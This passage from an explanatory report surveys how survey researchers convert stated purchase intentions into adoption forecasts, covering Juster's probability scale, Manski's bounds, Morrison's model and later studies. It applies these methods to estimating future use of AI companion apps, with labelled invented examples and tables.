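The follow-through rate for a product depends on how the pollster sorts people into intenders and non-intenders. In Juster's car survey, a strict definition of intenders (definitely or probably within six months) classes 7% of households as intenders (s), of whom 50% bought a car (c), compared with 15% of non-intenders (n). The loosest definition, which includes "don't know", gives s = 24%, c = 37% and n = 11%. Both purchase rates are lower under the looser definition, even though the households and their purchases are the same.

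Juster had already found this pattern in a much larger survey, described in *Introduction and Summary* (1964). In April 1958 he sent questionnaires to about 33,000 households that subscribed to Consumers Union, an American product-testing organisation. He divided them at random into five groups and asked each group a differently worded question about its buying plans. For any product, the more people who counted as intenders under a question's wording, the lower the purchase rates among both intenders and non-intenders.

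Juster proposed that everyone has some probability of buying, and that people say they intend to buy if their probability is above a cut-off implied by the question. "Will you definitely buy?" might have a cut-off of 80%, and "might you buy?" a cut-off of 30%. Someone with a 50% chance of buying is a non-intender on the first question and an intender on the second. When people like this move from non-intenders to intenders, the average probability of buying falls in both groups, because they are less likely to buy than the existing intenders and more likely to buy than the remaining non-intenders.

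A forecaster can't apply the follow-through rate from a strict question to a loose one. If half of the people who say "I plan to start using an AI companion in the next six months" do so, the rate may be far lower among people who say they "could ever" bond with a chatbot.

### What a yes or no can tell a forecaster

Even if people know themselves perfectly and answer honestly, their answers to a yes-or-no question give little information about uptake. Manski showed this in a 1990 journal article by working out the best case, in which each person knows their true chance of acting, given what they know at the time of the survey, and says yes if that chance is at least one half.

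The limits on uptake follow in three steps. Everyone who says yes has a chance between 50% and 100%, so the follow-through rate must be between 50% and 100% too. Everyone who says no has a chance below 50%, so the non-intender adoption rate must be between 0% and 50%. Putting the lowest values of both rates into the identity, and then the highest, gives:

lowest uptake = s × ½ + (1 − s) × 0 = s/2

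highest uptake = s × 1 + (1 − s) × ½ = (1 + s)/2

If 10% of people say they will use an AI companion, uptake could be anywhere from 5% to 55%, even if everyone judges their own chances correctly and answers yes or no according to which is more likely. The range is always 50 points wide, whatever share of people say yes and however many are interviewed. For example, if everyone has a 49% chance of using one, nobody says yes, but almost half will use one. Uptake would be only slightly higher if everyone had a 51% chance, although all of them would say yes.

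The demographers who reported the fertility figures treated the drop from 40.5% to 34.0% as a forecasting error, and suggested that women had failed to foresee how bad the times would be for having children. Manski argued that there may have been no error. Because 40.5% of the women intended to have a child, any outcome from about 20% to 70% would have been consistent with perfect self-knowledge.

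Survey results don't always fall within these limits. Manski also used a survey that asked young Americans in autumn 1973 what they expected to be doing in October 1974. Among men who expected to be working, 80% were, and so were 42% of those who did not expect to be. Both rates were possible under his assumptions. But about 17% of the men expected to be taking vocational or technical courses, and only 5% were, which is below the minimum of 9%. The fertility survey also had one result outside the limits. Of the women who said they intended to have their next child within two years, only 41% did, but the best case requires at least half.

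The invented example fails in the same way, since only 40% of its intenders followed through. Those people must have overestimated their chances or said yes when their chance was below one half. Manski's range measures how uncertain the forecast would be if respondents judged their chances correctly and answered accordingly, so it is not a safe margin of error for a poll about companions.

Forecasting total uptake from individual intentions also depends on people's outcomes being mostly independent. One person may use a companion after a breakup and another after moving to a new city, and in a large population such events average out. But if OpenAI made ChatGPT much more companionable, or a government banned companion apps, millions of people's chances would change at once. Uptake could then fall outside the forecast range even if everyone had judged their chances correctly when they answered.

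*Predicting Behavior from Intention-to-buy Measures* (Bemmaor, 1995) later extended the method with a model that converts stated intentions into purchase probabilities. The model gives upper and lower limits on the share of buyers, and these were consistent with actual purchases in several data sets. *Comparing Predictions and Outcomes* (Das, Dominitz and van Soest) extended the method to questions with several ordered answers instead of just yes and no.

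### Why probabilities do better

Most of the uncertainty in Manski's best case comes from rounding every chance to a yes or a no. If the pollster asks for the probability itself, the forecaster keeps the lost information and can simply take the average:

expected uptake = the average of everyone's stated probability

The average probability of adoption among intenders is their expected follow-through rate, and the average among non-intenders is their expected adoption rate. Weighting these two averages by group size gives the average probability for everyone, as in the earlier identity.

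In two hypothetical towns, 10% of people have a 60% chance of using an AI companion in the next year. In the first town, everyone else has a 2% chance, so expected uptake is 0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 2% = 7.8%. In the second, everyone else has a 40% chance, so expected uptake is 42%. In a yes-or-no poll, 10% of people in each town would say they intend to use one, but asking people for probabilities would reveal the difference between the towns.

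Adding "uncertain" as a third answer is of limited help. One person might choose it for any chance between 10% and 90%, and another only for a chance close to 50%. Manski points out that the answers are hard to interpret unless the researcher knows which chances respondents count as uncertain.

Asking people what they would do if they had to decide today doesn't solve the problem either, because that may differ from what they expect to do later. Someone who has no use for an AI companion now but is about to move to a city where they know nobody could truthfully answer no to "would you use one today?" and yes to "do you expect to be using one in six months?" For a forecast, Manski prefers the second question because it lets people take into account what may happen in the meantime.

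When Manski wrote, survey researchers rarely asked for probabilities because they tended to think people couldn't answer such questions sensibly, though market researchers had been experimenting with purchase probability scales for decades. If people misjudge their own chances, the average of their answers will be off by their average error. If they say 10% when the truth is 20%, the forecast will be half what it should be, however many people are surveyed.

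## How market researchers turn intentions into sales forecasts

In a 1989 study by Jamieson and Bass, cited by Morwitz, 70 to 90 percent of market research firms' clients said they regularly measured purchase intentions and used the results. Market researchers rarely take people's survey answers at face value. They multiply them by a correction factor estimated from earlier products for which they know both what people said and what people bought.

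### Weighting a five-point scale

The standard question, as Morwitz gives it, is "How likely are you to purchase product x in the next y months?" The five answers run from "definitely will buy" through "probably", "may or may not" and "probably will not" to "definitely will not buy". The simplest conversion gives a weight to each of the top two answers, equal to the share of those people who the forecaster thinks will really buy:

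forecast = (weight for "definitely" × share answering "definitely") + (weight for "probably" × share answering "probably")

Suppose 5% of people say they will definitely start using an AI companion in the next six months, and 15% say they probably will. With weights of 0.8 and 0.3, the forecast is 0.8 × 5% + 0.3 × 15% = 8.5%. With weights of 0.4 and 0.2, it is 5%. Neither pair looks unreasonable. In a survey of 1,000 people, sampling error would move the 8.5% forecast by about 1.2 points either way, while the choice of weights moves it by 3.5 points. Interviewing more people would therefore improve the forecast little unless the forecaster also had better weights.

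The rule also gives a weight of zero to everyone else, who make up 80% of the sample in this example. If 5% of them started using a companion anyway, they would add 4 points, raising uptake from 8.5% to 12.5%. In effect, the rule is the earlier equation for uptake with two follow-through rates instead of one and the non-intender adoption rate set to zero.

Forecasters get the weights from past studies. If 2,000 people in those studies said they would definitely buy and 800 of them did, the weight is 0.4. According to an article on MarketingProfs, a marketing website, the BASES forecasting model from the research company ACNielsen works this way and uses a weight of 0.75 for people who tick the top box.

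To justify a weight of 0.75 for AI companions, researchers would have to find people who say they intend to use one and later check how many did. No published survey of companions seems to have done this. Zhang and colleagues' year-long follow-up can't provide this weight, because everyone in it already used Character.AI. Weights borrowed from ordinary products may be too high for companions. In three field studies, Alexander (2008) found that people followed through less often on intentions to buy really new products than on intentions to buy improved versions of familiar ones, and that the difference grew with time.

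Even weights from the right product can mislead, because asking people about an intention seems to make them more likely to act on it. The MarketingProfs article summarises research by Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz on customers of a French online grocer and on American buyers of cars and computers. They compared people who had answered an intention survey with similar people who hadn't, using demographic data and past behaviour to estimate what intentions the second group would have stated. The correlation between estimated intentions and purchases was on average 58% higher among people who had taken the survey. Answering the question made people with positive intentions buy more and people with negative intentions buy less.

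A forecaster who estimates the two rates from survey respondents will therefore tend to overestimate the follow-through rate and underestimate the non-intender adoption rate among people who weren't surveyed. For a popular product, the first error matters more, so the forecast is too high. For a product that few people plan to use, the errors may cancel out, or the forecast may even be too low. In the earlier invented example, if the rates among unsurveyed people were 35% and 9% instead of 40% and 8%, uptake would be 11.6% instead of 11.2%.

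### Juster's probability scale

A pollster who asks people to estimate their chance of buying doesn't need weights. *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* (Juster, 1966) describes how hard it was to find a question that worked.

In one early attempt, researchers showed 97 households a card called a "Plan-o-meter", which ran from 10 for certain plans to 0 for "no plans at all". The answers bunched at the three labelled points, 10, 5 and 0, and were no more informative than those from an ordinary intention survey. Juster thought the problem was that the question was still about plans, so a household with no plan but a fair chance of buying would have answered 0.

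The next version, which the US Census Bureau tried on 192 households near Detroit in 1963, asked about chances instead. It labelled the midpoint "50-50" and described every other point only in words, such as "somewhat better than even chance", and many people chose the midpoint. The final version asked "what are the prospects that some member of your family will buy" the product within a given number of months. The researchers attached odds to all eleven points on the scale, and answers no longer bunched in the middle. A 10 meant "certain, practically certain (99 in 100)", a 5 meant "fairly good possibility (5 in 10)", and a 0 meant "no chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)".

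The bureau tested this scale in the July 1964 survey described earlier, giving it to the same households a few days after the usual intention question. The new scale identified most of the 32 car buyers who had said they had no plans to buy. Of the 300 households with no plans, 180 also put their chance of buying at zero for the next six, twelve and twenty-four months, and only 8 of them (4%) bought a car. The other 120 gave a chance above zero for at least one period, and 24 of them (20%) bought one. Everyone who had answered "don't know" to the intention question gave a probability.

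The probabilities explained about 17% of the variation in who bought a car, compared with 9% for the intention question. Once Juster knew a household's probability, its stated intention didn't improve the prediction. The scale did less well for household appliances but still explained more than intentions did.

Researchers forecast the overall purchase rate by averaging people's stated probabilities. Households put their chance of buying a car within six months at 12% on average, and 17% bought one. The forecast was nearly a third too low, but closer than the 7% who had said they would definitely or probably buy. The error is surprising because the autumn strike at the car makers should have pushed purchases below what people expected. The forecast in the Detroit trial was also too low, at 17% against a purchase rate of 22%. People seemed to expect to buy later than they did. Their stated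 chance of buying within twelve months predicted their purchases over six months better than their stated six-month chance did.

For rare purchases, forecasters also have to decide how to count answers of 0. The survey asked 451 households about six appliances each, and 88% of the answers for the next twelve months were 0. Juster reasoned that a 0 might stand for any chance up to 5%, and so could count as 2.5%. The average chance was 6.8% when counted that way, and 4.6% if a 0 meant no chance at all. Six months of purchases didn't establish which was right, because 6.8% looked too high and 4.6% too low. A survey about AI companions would probably have the same problem. If 90% of people answered 0, counting each of those answers as 2.5% would add more than 2 points to the forecast, about half of Pew's 4% figure for companionship.

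Juster's scale can produce a forecast without past sales, but only past sales can show whether people's stated probabilities are too low, as they were for cars, or too high. Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz (2002) similarly concluded in *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting* that intention questions are more useful when they ask for probabilities, and that forecasters need to convert stated intentions before using them. For AI companions, nobody has the record of stated probabilities and later use needed to tell which way to adjust.

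### Morrison's model

In 1979 Donald Morrison proposed a model that corrects stated intentions for three problems. People often give different answers when asked the same question twice, events after the survey change what they want, and a whole population may systematically overstate or understate its chances of buying.

To apply the model, the forecaster first turns each answer into a number x between 0 and 1. On a five-point scale, "definitely will buy" becomes 1, "probably" becomes 0.75, and so on down to 0. The expected chance that a person will buy is then:

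chance of buying = m + (1 − d) × r × (x − m) − b

Here m is the average answer in the survey, r is the reliability of the answers, d is the chance that a person's intention changes after the survey, and b is the bias.

The term r × (x − m) corrects for unreliable answers. Morrison assumed that each person has a true intention, which is a probability, and that their answer depends partly on luck. On a five-point scale, the answer behaves like the number of heads in four tosses of a coin that lands heads with that probability. If someone gives the top answer, luck has probably raised it, so the best guess at their true intention is somewhere between their answer and the average. How far it is from their answer depends on how much people's true intentions differ. Morrison described these intentions with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1 with two parameters,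 α and β. The reliability is then r = k / (k + α + β), where k is the number of tosses. It is also the expected correlation between people's answers on two occasions if their true intentions stayed the same.

The factor (1 − d) accounts for people changing their intentions after the survey. Morrison assumed that each person has a chance d of replacing their intention with one drawn at random from the same distribution. The new intention equals m on average, so the larger d is, the less the original answers affect the forecast. Finally, b lowers everyone's chance of buying by the same amount if people overstate their intentions, or raises it if b is negative.

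The next table applies the formula to an invented survey about AI companions, with the same 5% and 15% as before. The average answer is m = 0.30, and the other values are r = 0.5 (from α = 1.2 and β = 2.8), d = 0.2 and b = 0.18. Someone who answers "definitely" has a chance of 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.70 − 0.18 = 0.40.

| Answer | x | Share of people | Chance of use | Contribution to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
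| Definitely will | 1 | 5% | 40% | 2.0 points |
| Probably will | 0.75 | 15% | 30% | 4.5 points |
| May or may not | 0.5 | 15% | 20% | 3.0 points |
| Probably will not | 0.25 | 25% | 10% | 2.5 points |
| Definitely will not | 0 | 40% | 0% | 0 points |
| Everyone | 0.30 (average) | 100% | | 12% |

The fourth column gives every answer a weight. Nearly half of the forecast comes from people who did not say they definitely or probably would, and the simple weighting rule would have left them out.

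Of the three corrections, only the bias term, b, affects the total. It is the average stated intention minus the share of people who buy. Averaged over everyone, x − m is zero, so r and d drop out and the forecast is m − b, or 0.30 − 0.18 = 12%. Unreliable answers and changes of mind blur the difference between likely and unlikely buyers, but in this model they don't change the number of buyers. A forecaster could estimate r for companions by asking the same people twice. To estimate b, they would need to know how many people went on to use one, which is what they are trying to forecast. In practice they would have to take b from an earlier survey about a similar product. If b were 0.10 instead of 0.18, the forecast would be 20%.

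Kalwani and Silk (1982), in *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures*, checked parts of the model against data. They had people rate new product ideas twice on a seven-point scale, and the answers were about as consistent as the model predicts. They also reanalysed several datasets on intentions and later purchases. For durable goods, each step up the scale went with about the same increase in the purchase rate, as in the table above. For branded packaged goods, a line that bent at a threshold fitted better than a straight one.

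A threshold could change a forecast a lot. If only people who gave the top two answers in the invented survey became users, 40% of the first group and 20% of the second, the forecast would fall from 12% to 5%. It isn't clear which pattern AI companions would follow. Like packaged goods, they are cheap to try and come in competing brands. But pollsters usually ask about companions as a category, and the durable goods Kalwani and Silk studied were categories too. Finding out which pattern applies would again take purchase or usage records for people at every point on the scale.

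### Forecasts for cars and computers

In *Stated intentions and purchase behavior*, Sun and Morwitz (2010) compared Morrison's model with several later ones, using data on real purchases. One was Bemmaor's extension of Morrison's model, which lets intenders and non-intenders differ in how likely they are to change their minds. Another was Sun and Morwitz's own "unified model", which works with individual households, so people who gave the same answer can have different chances of buying.

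The unified model estimates a household's true intention from its circumstances, such as income, occupation and the age of its car. It allows for exaggeration by assuming that some people have a default answer, unrelated to their true intention, and report whichever of the two is higher. It also allows circumstances to change after the survey. For instance, households that bought a car became slightly less likely to buy a computer. Finally, it includes a correlation between true intentions and purchases, because people may not act on even an honest, stable intention.

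Sun and Morwitz fitted the models to one set of households and forecast the purchases of another set surveyed about a year later. They surveyed the second set about computers in January 1987 and about cars in late 1989. The table gives the number of households that bought within twelve months. The two columns for the unified model use its simpler version, in which the same factors affect all households equally.

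| | Actual buyers | Morrison | Bemmaor | Unified, with past purchases | Unified, without past purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars: 95 intenders | 42 | 38 | 52 | 43 | 44 |
| Cars: 905 non-intenders | 9 | 114 | 43 | 11 | 12 |
| Cars: total | 51 | 152 | 95 | 54 | 56 |
| Computers: 250 intenders | 123 | 109 | 114 | 127 | 132 |
| Computers: 855 non-intenders | 13 | 29 | 45 | 15 | 18 |
| Computers: total | 136 | 138 | 159 | 142 | 150 |

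For cars, Morrison's model did well on intenders but predicted three times as many buyers overall as there were, because it gave each of the 905 non-intenders a 12.6% chance of buying when only 1% of them did. Assuming that all 95 intenders would buy and nobody else would have been more accurate. The error may be due more to how Sun and Morwitz fitted the model than to the model itself. In the earlier set of households, 5% had bought a car, and a bias term chosen to match that figure would have brought the forecast total close to 5%, or about 50 buyers.

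For computers, Morrison's model gave the most accurate total, predicting 138 buyers against an actual 136, but only because two larger errors nearly cancelled out. It predicted 14 too few buyers among intenders and 16 too many among non-intenders. The unified model was more accurate for both groups but slightly less accurate on the total. Someone deciding whom to send a brochure would prefer the unified model, but its advantage over the older models in forecasting total uptake is clear only for cars.

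The last column is the most relevant to AI companions, because it shows how accurate the unified model's forecasts are without records of past purchases. In place of the missing estimates, Sun and Morwitz assumed that the same factors affect intentions and purchases in the same way, that true intentions don't change, and that the correlation between true intentions and purchases is 0.53, the average that Sheppard and colleagues had found. The forecasts were only 10% too high for both products.

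However, Sun and Morwitz also tried correlations of 0.15, 0.76 and 0.92, and reported the results for 0.53 because it gave the best predictions. A forecaster can't choose that way before the purchases happen, although 0.53 would have been a natural first guess. The model also assumes that people exaggerate their intentions. Sun and Morwitz estimated that about 13% of people with no real intention of buying a computer within a year said they would buy one in seven to twelve months, which they attributed partly to the appeal of new technology. With AI companions, embarrassment may lead people to understate their intentions instead. Sun and Morwitz note that one can build a similar model for understating, but the forecaster would first have to know whether exaggerating or understating was more common.

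When there are no past purchases to learn from, Sun and Morwitz recommend a small pilot study or data from a closely related product. A pilot for AI companions would be fairly simple, since a researcher could ask a few thousand people about their plans, then ask six months later what they had done. Finding a related product is harder because it isn't obvious whether a companion is more like a dating app, a video game or ChatGPT.

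### Products with no sales history

Some researchers have tried to improve the question so that the answers need less correction. In *Innovation diffusion*, De Marez and Verleye (2004) designed an interview for products not yet on sale and tested it by asking 836 people in Belgium about third-generation mobile phone service. The interviewer first explained the service and asked how interested the person was in subscribing. They then discussed its features, its price and what might put the person off. The interviewer then described two offers tailored to the person. One had only the features they wanted, at a price they had said they would pay. The other was a little too expensive or came with features they didn't want. People who said they would immediately take even the worse offer counted as likely innovators.

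The method needs no sales data, but it only ranks people by how readily they would adopt a product and doesn't estimate how many in each group will adopt it. Its main lesson for polls about AI companions is that respondents should all judge the same product. A pollster could describe a particular companion and its price, then ask respondents about it.

De Marez and Verleye also point out that diffusion models, which project a product's growth from its early sales, need data from at least the first couple of months after launch. AI companions have been on the market for years, so in principle such data exist, but the companies hold most of them.

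Koert van Ittersum and Fred Feinberg developed a question that also covers timing, which they call cumulative timed intent. People give their chance of having adopted a product by each of several dates. Someone might give a 10% chance of having started to use an AI companion within six months, 25% within a year and 40% within two years. Subtracting each answer from the next gives the chance of starting in each period, such as 15% for the second half of the first year. The format may also help with the problem Juster found, since a person who answers 0 for the next six months can still give a higher chance for later dates.

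Van Ittersum and Feinberg (2014) tested the method on mobile phones with GPS, which were then new, in a study of 354 students at a large American university. Their article, *I Will … Sooner or Later*, first appeared in the marketing journal GfK MIR in 2012. Half of the students estimated how likely they were to have bought such a phone by each of a series of dates, three months apart, over the next 36 months. The other half answered two conventional questions, how likely they were to buy one and when. About 40% of the students then answered follow-up surveys every six months for two years.

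The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and used it to predict whether that person would buy within the two years. These predictions were right for 84.3% of people, including 80.6% of those who bought a GPS phone and 87.2% of those who didn't. The conventional questions did worse, especially at identifying buyers. The new method also predicted purchase dates more accurately, with an average error of 3.6 months, compared with 5.5 and 8.8 months for the two conventional questions.

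A hit rate is the share of people whose behavior was predicted correctly, and by itself it is a weak guide to the accuracy of the predicted sales total. The published percentages fit a group of 70 people, of whom 31 bought a GPS phone and 39 did not. On those numbers, the method correctly identified 25 of the buyers, missed 6, and wrongly predicted that 5 other people would buy. It therefore predicted 30 buyers, one fewer than the actual number. If all 11 errors had been people wrongly predicted to buy, the hit rate would still have been 84.3%, but the method would have predicted 42 buyers.

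Hit rates are even less informative when few people adopt a product. Suppose 50 people in a population of 1,000 will start using an AI companion, and the method is as accurate for users and for non-users as it was for the GPS phones. It would correctly identify about 40 of the 50 users, but it would also wrongly classify about 122 of the other 950 people (12.8%) as users. The forecast would be 162 users, more than three times the actual number. The method's hit rate would still be 87%, and predicting that nobody would use a companion would raise it to 95%.

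A forecaster who wants the total can avoid this problem by averaging everyone's stated chances for each date instead of sorting people into users and non-users. Cumulative timed intent suits that purpose and needs no past sales data. It is unclear whether the average would be accurate for AI companions, because the evidence comes from about 70 students and one product, phones. People also replace their phones regularly, every 24 months on average according to van Ittersum and Feinberg, so the students had a good idea of when they would next face the choice. People have no similar cycle to help them predict when they might start confiding in a chatbot.

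## When purchase intentions forecast well and when they fail

Without records linking intentions to later use of AI companions, a forecaster has to borrow a correction factor from data on something else. The table below gives the share of intenders who followed through and the share of non-intenders who adopted anyway in the surveys described so far. The last column shows the uptake each pair of rates implies in a population where 10% of people intend to use a companion.

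| Behaviour | Period | Follow-through rate | Non-intender adoption rate | Forecast uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having another child, US women, 1970 | 5 years | 66% | 12% | 17% |
| Buying a car, US households, 1964 | 6 months | 50% | 15% | 18% |
| Buying a car, US households, late 1989 | 12 months | 44% | 1% | 5% |
| Buying a computer, US households, 1987 | 12 months | 49% | 1.5% | 6% |
| Health behaviours, medians from Sheeran's review | varied | 53% | 7% | 12% |

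The follow-through rates are fairly similar, but adoption rates among non-intenders range from 1% to 15%, so the same survey answer gives forecasts from 5% to 18%. Even the two car surveys give forecasts that differ more than threefold. Their questions, samples and periods differed, which may explain most of the gap, but a forecast that reuses a rate still depends on the conditions in which that rate was measured.

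### Conditions that favour intentions

In 1985 the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong listed six conditions under which intentions should be useful for forecasting: the event is important, people have a plan, they can carry it out, new information is unlikely to change it before the forecast date, the pollster can reach the person who decides, and that person answers correctly. Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000), in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, judge that short-term plans to buy expensive things usually meet these conditions.

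AI companions clearly meet two of the six conditions. People can easily carry out a plan to use one, since many chatbots are free and already on their phones. Pollsters can also reach the person who decides, because using a companion is usually a private decision (except perhaps for teenagers whose parents control their phones). A car survey, by contrast, may interview one spouse about a purchase that the other will make.

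The other four conditions are harder to meet. Trying a chatbot takes so little effort that people have little reason to plan it months ahead. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a candy bar, which shoppers may not plan to buy in the next month but realise they probably will. For such purchases, the researchers think asking about expectations or probabilities may work better than asking about intentions. New information can also easily change people's minds about companions, because chatbots improve quickly and a breakup can suddenly make one more appealing. And some people will answer incorrectly, out of embarrassment or because they don't think of ChatGPT as a companion.

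AI companions are easy to start using, so people who intend to use one are more likely to follow through, which makes intention surveys more accurate. But people who don't intend to use one are also more likely to start, which makes the surveys less accurate. A household with no plan to buy a car would have to spend thousands of dollars if it changed its mind, while someone with no plan to confide in a chatbot can start after one bad evening. When non-intenders outnumber intenders nine to one, the error from non-intenders who start could easily outweigh the accuracy gained from intenders who follow through.

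The type of product also matters. In *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures*, Kalwani and Silk found that purchase rates rose steadily with intentions for durable goods, but only past a threshold for packaged goods. They suspected that the systematic errors in people's answers also have different sources for the two types. That is a reason to doubt weights borrowed from cars and appliances when forecasting uptake of AI companions. Weights from packaged goods may be no better, since people don't choose a confidant the way they choose household products.

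Another difference is that buying a car is a single event, while using a companion can go on for years. Rates learned from purchases are therefore best suited to forecasting how many people will try a companion. A forecast of regular use also needs a separate estimate of the share of those people who keep using it. If 12% of people try a companion and a third of them become regular users, 4% of people will be regular users.

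### Intentions against past sales

An intention survey is worth paying for only if it improves on a forecast that costs almost nothing. The simplest such forecast assumes that next year's sales will equal this year's, or that part of the recent trend will continue. In 1997, Lee, Elango and Schnaars found that this kind of extrapolation was more accurate than buying intentions for cars and houses.

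Armstrong and colleagues repeated the comparison with other data. They used surveys of French car buyers from 1977 to 1988, American car buyers from 1961 to 1965 and from 1987 to 1989, and Americans who might subscribe to wireless telephone service from 1993 to 1996. They turned intentions into forecasts in four ways, each of which used an earlier period's purchases to correct the answers. One method, based on Morrison's model, was:

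forecast share of buyers = average intention now − bias in the previous period

If average intention was 30% last year and 20% of people bought, the bias is 10 points. Subtracting that from an average intention of 33% this year gives a forecast of 23%. The other methods can apply different corrections to intenders and non-intenders, or to each possible answer.

All four methods were more accurate than extrapolation on every data set, and averaging their forecasts was usually more accurate still. The combined forecast's errors were 43% smaller than extrapolation's for American cars in the 1980s, 33% smaller for American cars in the 1960s and 26% smaller for French cars. For wireless service they were 24% to 39% smaller, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made.

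The gain was small in absolute terms, at least for French cars, because extrapolation was already accurate. About 20% of the French respondents bought a car in any given year, and a forecast of no change missed the true share by only 0.66 percentage points on average, compared with about half a point for the combined forecast. There is also less evidence than the number of respondents suggests, because the three sets of car data allowed only 17 forecasts. The wireless surveys had just 100 respondents for each forecast period. If 20 of them subscribed in one period, chance alone would typically change the next figure by four or five people.

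Intentions reduced forecast error about as much for wireless service as for cars, although Armstrong and colleagues had expected them to be less useful for wireless because subscribing was a less important decision in a fast-changing market. The six conditions are therefore only a rough guide, and failing four of them isn't enough reason to dismiss a survey about AI companions.

It remains unclear why Lee and colleagues got the opposite result. When Armstrong and colleagues applied their own method to the earlier data, extrapolation still did better for all six types of car and house purchase. When they applied the earlier method to their own data, intentions still did better. Differences in the data therefore seem to explain the conflicting results. Lee and colleagues used a monthly survey of about 3,000 households by the Conference Board, an American business research organisation. Households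 answered yes, no or maybe to whether anyone planned to buy a car or a house in the next six months. Nobody asked them later what they had bought, so the sales figures came from other sources. Armstrong and colleagues had data on the intentions and later purchases of the same people.

Polls about AI companions look more like the Conference Board's survey. YouGov asks one group of people whether they could bond with a chatbot and Pew asks another whether they use one for companionship, so the answers can't be matched person by person. Suppose a forecaster compared the 12% in YouGov's poll of October 16, 2025 with Pew's 4% and concluded that openness exceeds use by 8 points. If a later survey put openness at 6%, as YouGov's survey for Yahoo did after only a week, subtracting 8 points would give a forecast of −2%. Armstrong and colleagues also got some negative forecasts when they applied this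 formula to the Conference Board data, and replaced them with zero. The correction works only if the bias stays the same from one survey to the next, and for companions a change in the preceding questions may be enough to alter it.

All of the products in these comparisons had a sales history, and every method needed at least one earlier period for which the researchers knew both intentions and purchases. Armstrong and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about new products. People have used AI companions for years, but pollsters have rarely measured that use twice in the same way, so extrapolating from past use is difficult too. If Pew repeated its 2026 question about companionship word for word, forecasters would at least have a trend to compare intentions with.

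Past trends may be a poor guide if AI companions change quickly. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that intentions may deserve more weight when people expect large changes and have good information about their own future behaviour. Large changes seem likely with AI companions, but people probably do not know how they will respond to those changes.

### Really new products

A correction factor learned from familiar products may also overpredict uptake of an unfamiliar one. *Learning, Thinking, Buying, Using* (Alexander, 2008) tested this with 28 communication and entertainment products on the market in 2004. People who intended to acquire a product within six months rated how certain they were of its benefits, how well they understood the trade-off between its benefits and costs, how much they would have to change their behaviour, and whether it would let them do things they couldn't easily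 do already. Alexander averaged these ratings into a newness score for each product, which was lowest for flat-screen televisions and highest for blogging services.

The score measures how new a product feels, which can differ from how recently it appeared. Flat-screen and streaming television came out in the same year, according to Alexander, but people found streaming much newer because it was less clear what they would gain and they expected to have to change their habits.

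People were less likely to intend to acquire newer products, and less likely to follow through when they did. Among 2,692 members of an online panel, non-owners were more than four times as likely to intend to acquire the least new products as the newest ones. About four months later, 620 people reported whether they had followed through on a total of 1,738 intentions. In Alexander's model, the follow-through rate was 28% to 37% for flat-screen televisions and 13% to 19% for blogging. Some people presumably followed through in the remaining two months, so the final rates were probably higher.

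Blogging is the closest of these products to an AI companion, since people could start at home at little or no cost. Its low rate of follow-through suggests that people may not act on their intentions even when doing so is cheap and easy.

The 1,738 intentions concerned only 22 products, which weakens the evidence that newness caused the difference. Blogging, for example, may have had a low rate for some other reason. When Alexander treated each product as a single observation, follow-through was still lower for newer products, but the relationship was clearly distinguishable from chance only after he adjusted for price and for how many people already owned the product.

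The effect of time was more robust. In the first month, a product's newness made no clear difference to whether people followed through on their intentions. After that, among people who still hadn't acquired the product, the chance of doing so rose each month if it was familiar and fell if it was very new. A one-month pilot study of AI companions could therefore miss most of the effect of newness.

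Alexander's explanation is that people think mostly about a product's benefits when a purchase is far off, and more about its costs and inconveniences when the time comes. Really new products tend to have larger benefits and larger costs, so the change of perspective hurts them more. In his example, benefits count double when people state an intention and costs count double when they buy:

| | Benefit | Cost | Value when stating an intention | Value when buying |
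|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar product | 1 | 1 | 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 2 × 1 = −1 |
| Really new product | 2 | 3 | 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 | 2 − 2 × 3 = −4 |

Both products look equally good in the survey, but the really new one loses much more of its appeal by the time of purchase. Alexander acknowledges that the theory can't explain why follow-through on familiar products rose over time. In a further study, he found that MBA students who intended to acquire newer products had thought less about where and when they would do so. The students also came across less new information about newer products. That second finding probably doesn't apply to AI companions, which are often in the news.

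How new an AI companion feels will depend on the respondent's experience with chatbots. Someone who uses ChatGPT at work every day would hardly have to change their behaviour to tell it about an argument with their sister. For someone who has never used a chatbot, a companion may count as really new on all four of Alexander's questions. By Pew's measure, US adults are split about evenly between chatbot users and everyone else, so a forecaster should estimate a separate follow-through rate for each group. It would also help if pollsters added those four questions to their surveys.

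Newness matters less for total uptake than these differences in follow-through suggest. If 10% of people intend to use a companion, cutting the follow-through rate from 32% to 16% lowers the forecast by 1.6 percentage points. The forecast would drop by the same amount if the share of non-intenders who adopt fell by 1.8 points, and the first table shows far larger differences in that share. Alexander's follow-up didn't measure adoption by non-intenders, because he asked people only about products they had said they intended to acquire.

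Forecasts of how much people will use an AI companion may also be less accurate because the product is new. In related work, Alexander and two colleagues found that people about to acquire a really new product misjudged their initial use of it by more than people about to acquire a familiar one.

### The effect of being asked

Another weakness of correction factors is that researchers estimate them from survey panels. The work by Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz described earlier suggests that answering an intention survey makes people act more in line with their intentions.

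In the invented example used earlier, 40% of intenders and 8% of non-intenders who took a survey went on to use the product, compared with 35% and 9% among everyone else. A forecast based on the survey-takers' rates would be too high if more than about 17% of the population were intenders, and too low if fewer were. If 60% were intenders, the forecast would be 27.2% and actual uptake 24.6%. Probably fewer than 17% of people intend to use an AI companion, so with these rates the forecast would be slightly too low.

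*A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect* (Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues, 2016) combined 104 studies of how asking people about a behaviour changes what they do. Researchers have found such effects on behaviours including voting, exercise, recycling, cheating in college and purchases. The meta-analysis found some support for each of four kinds of explanation, which have different implications for AI companions.

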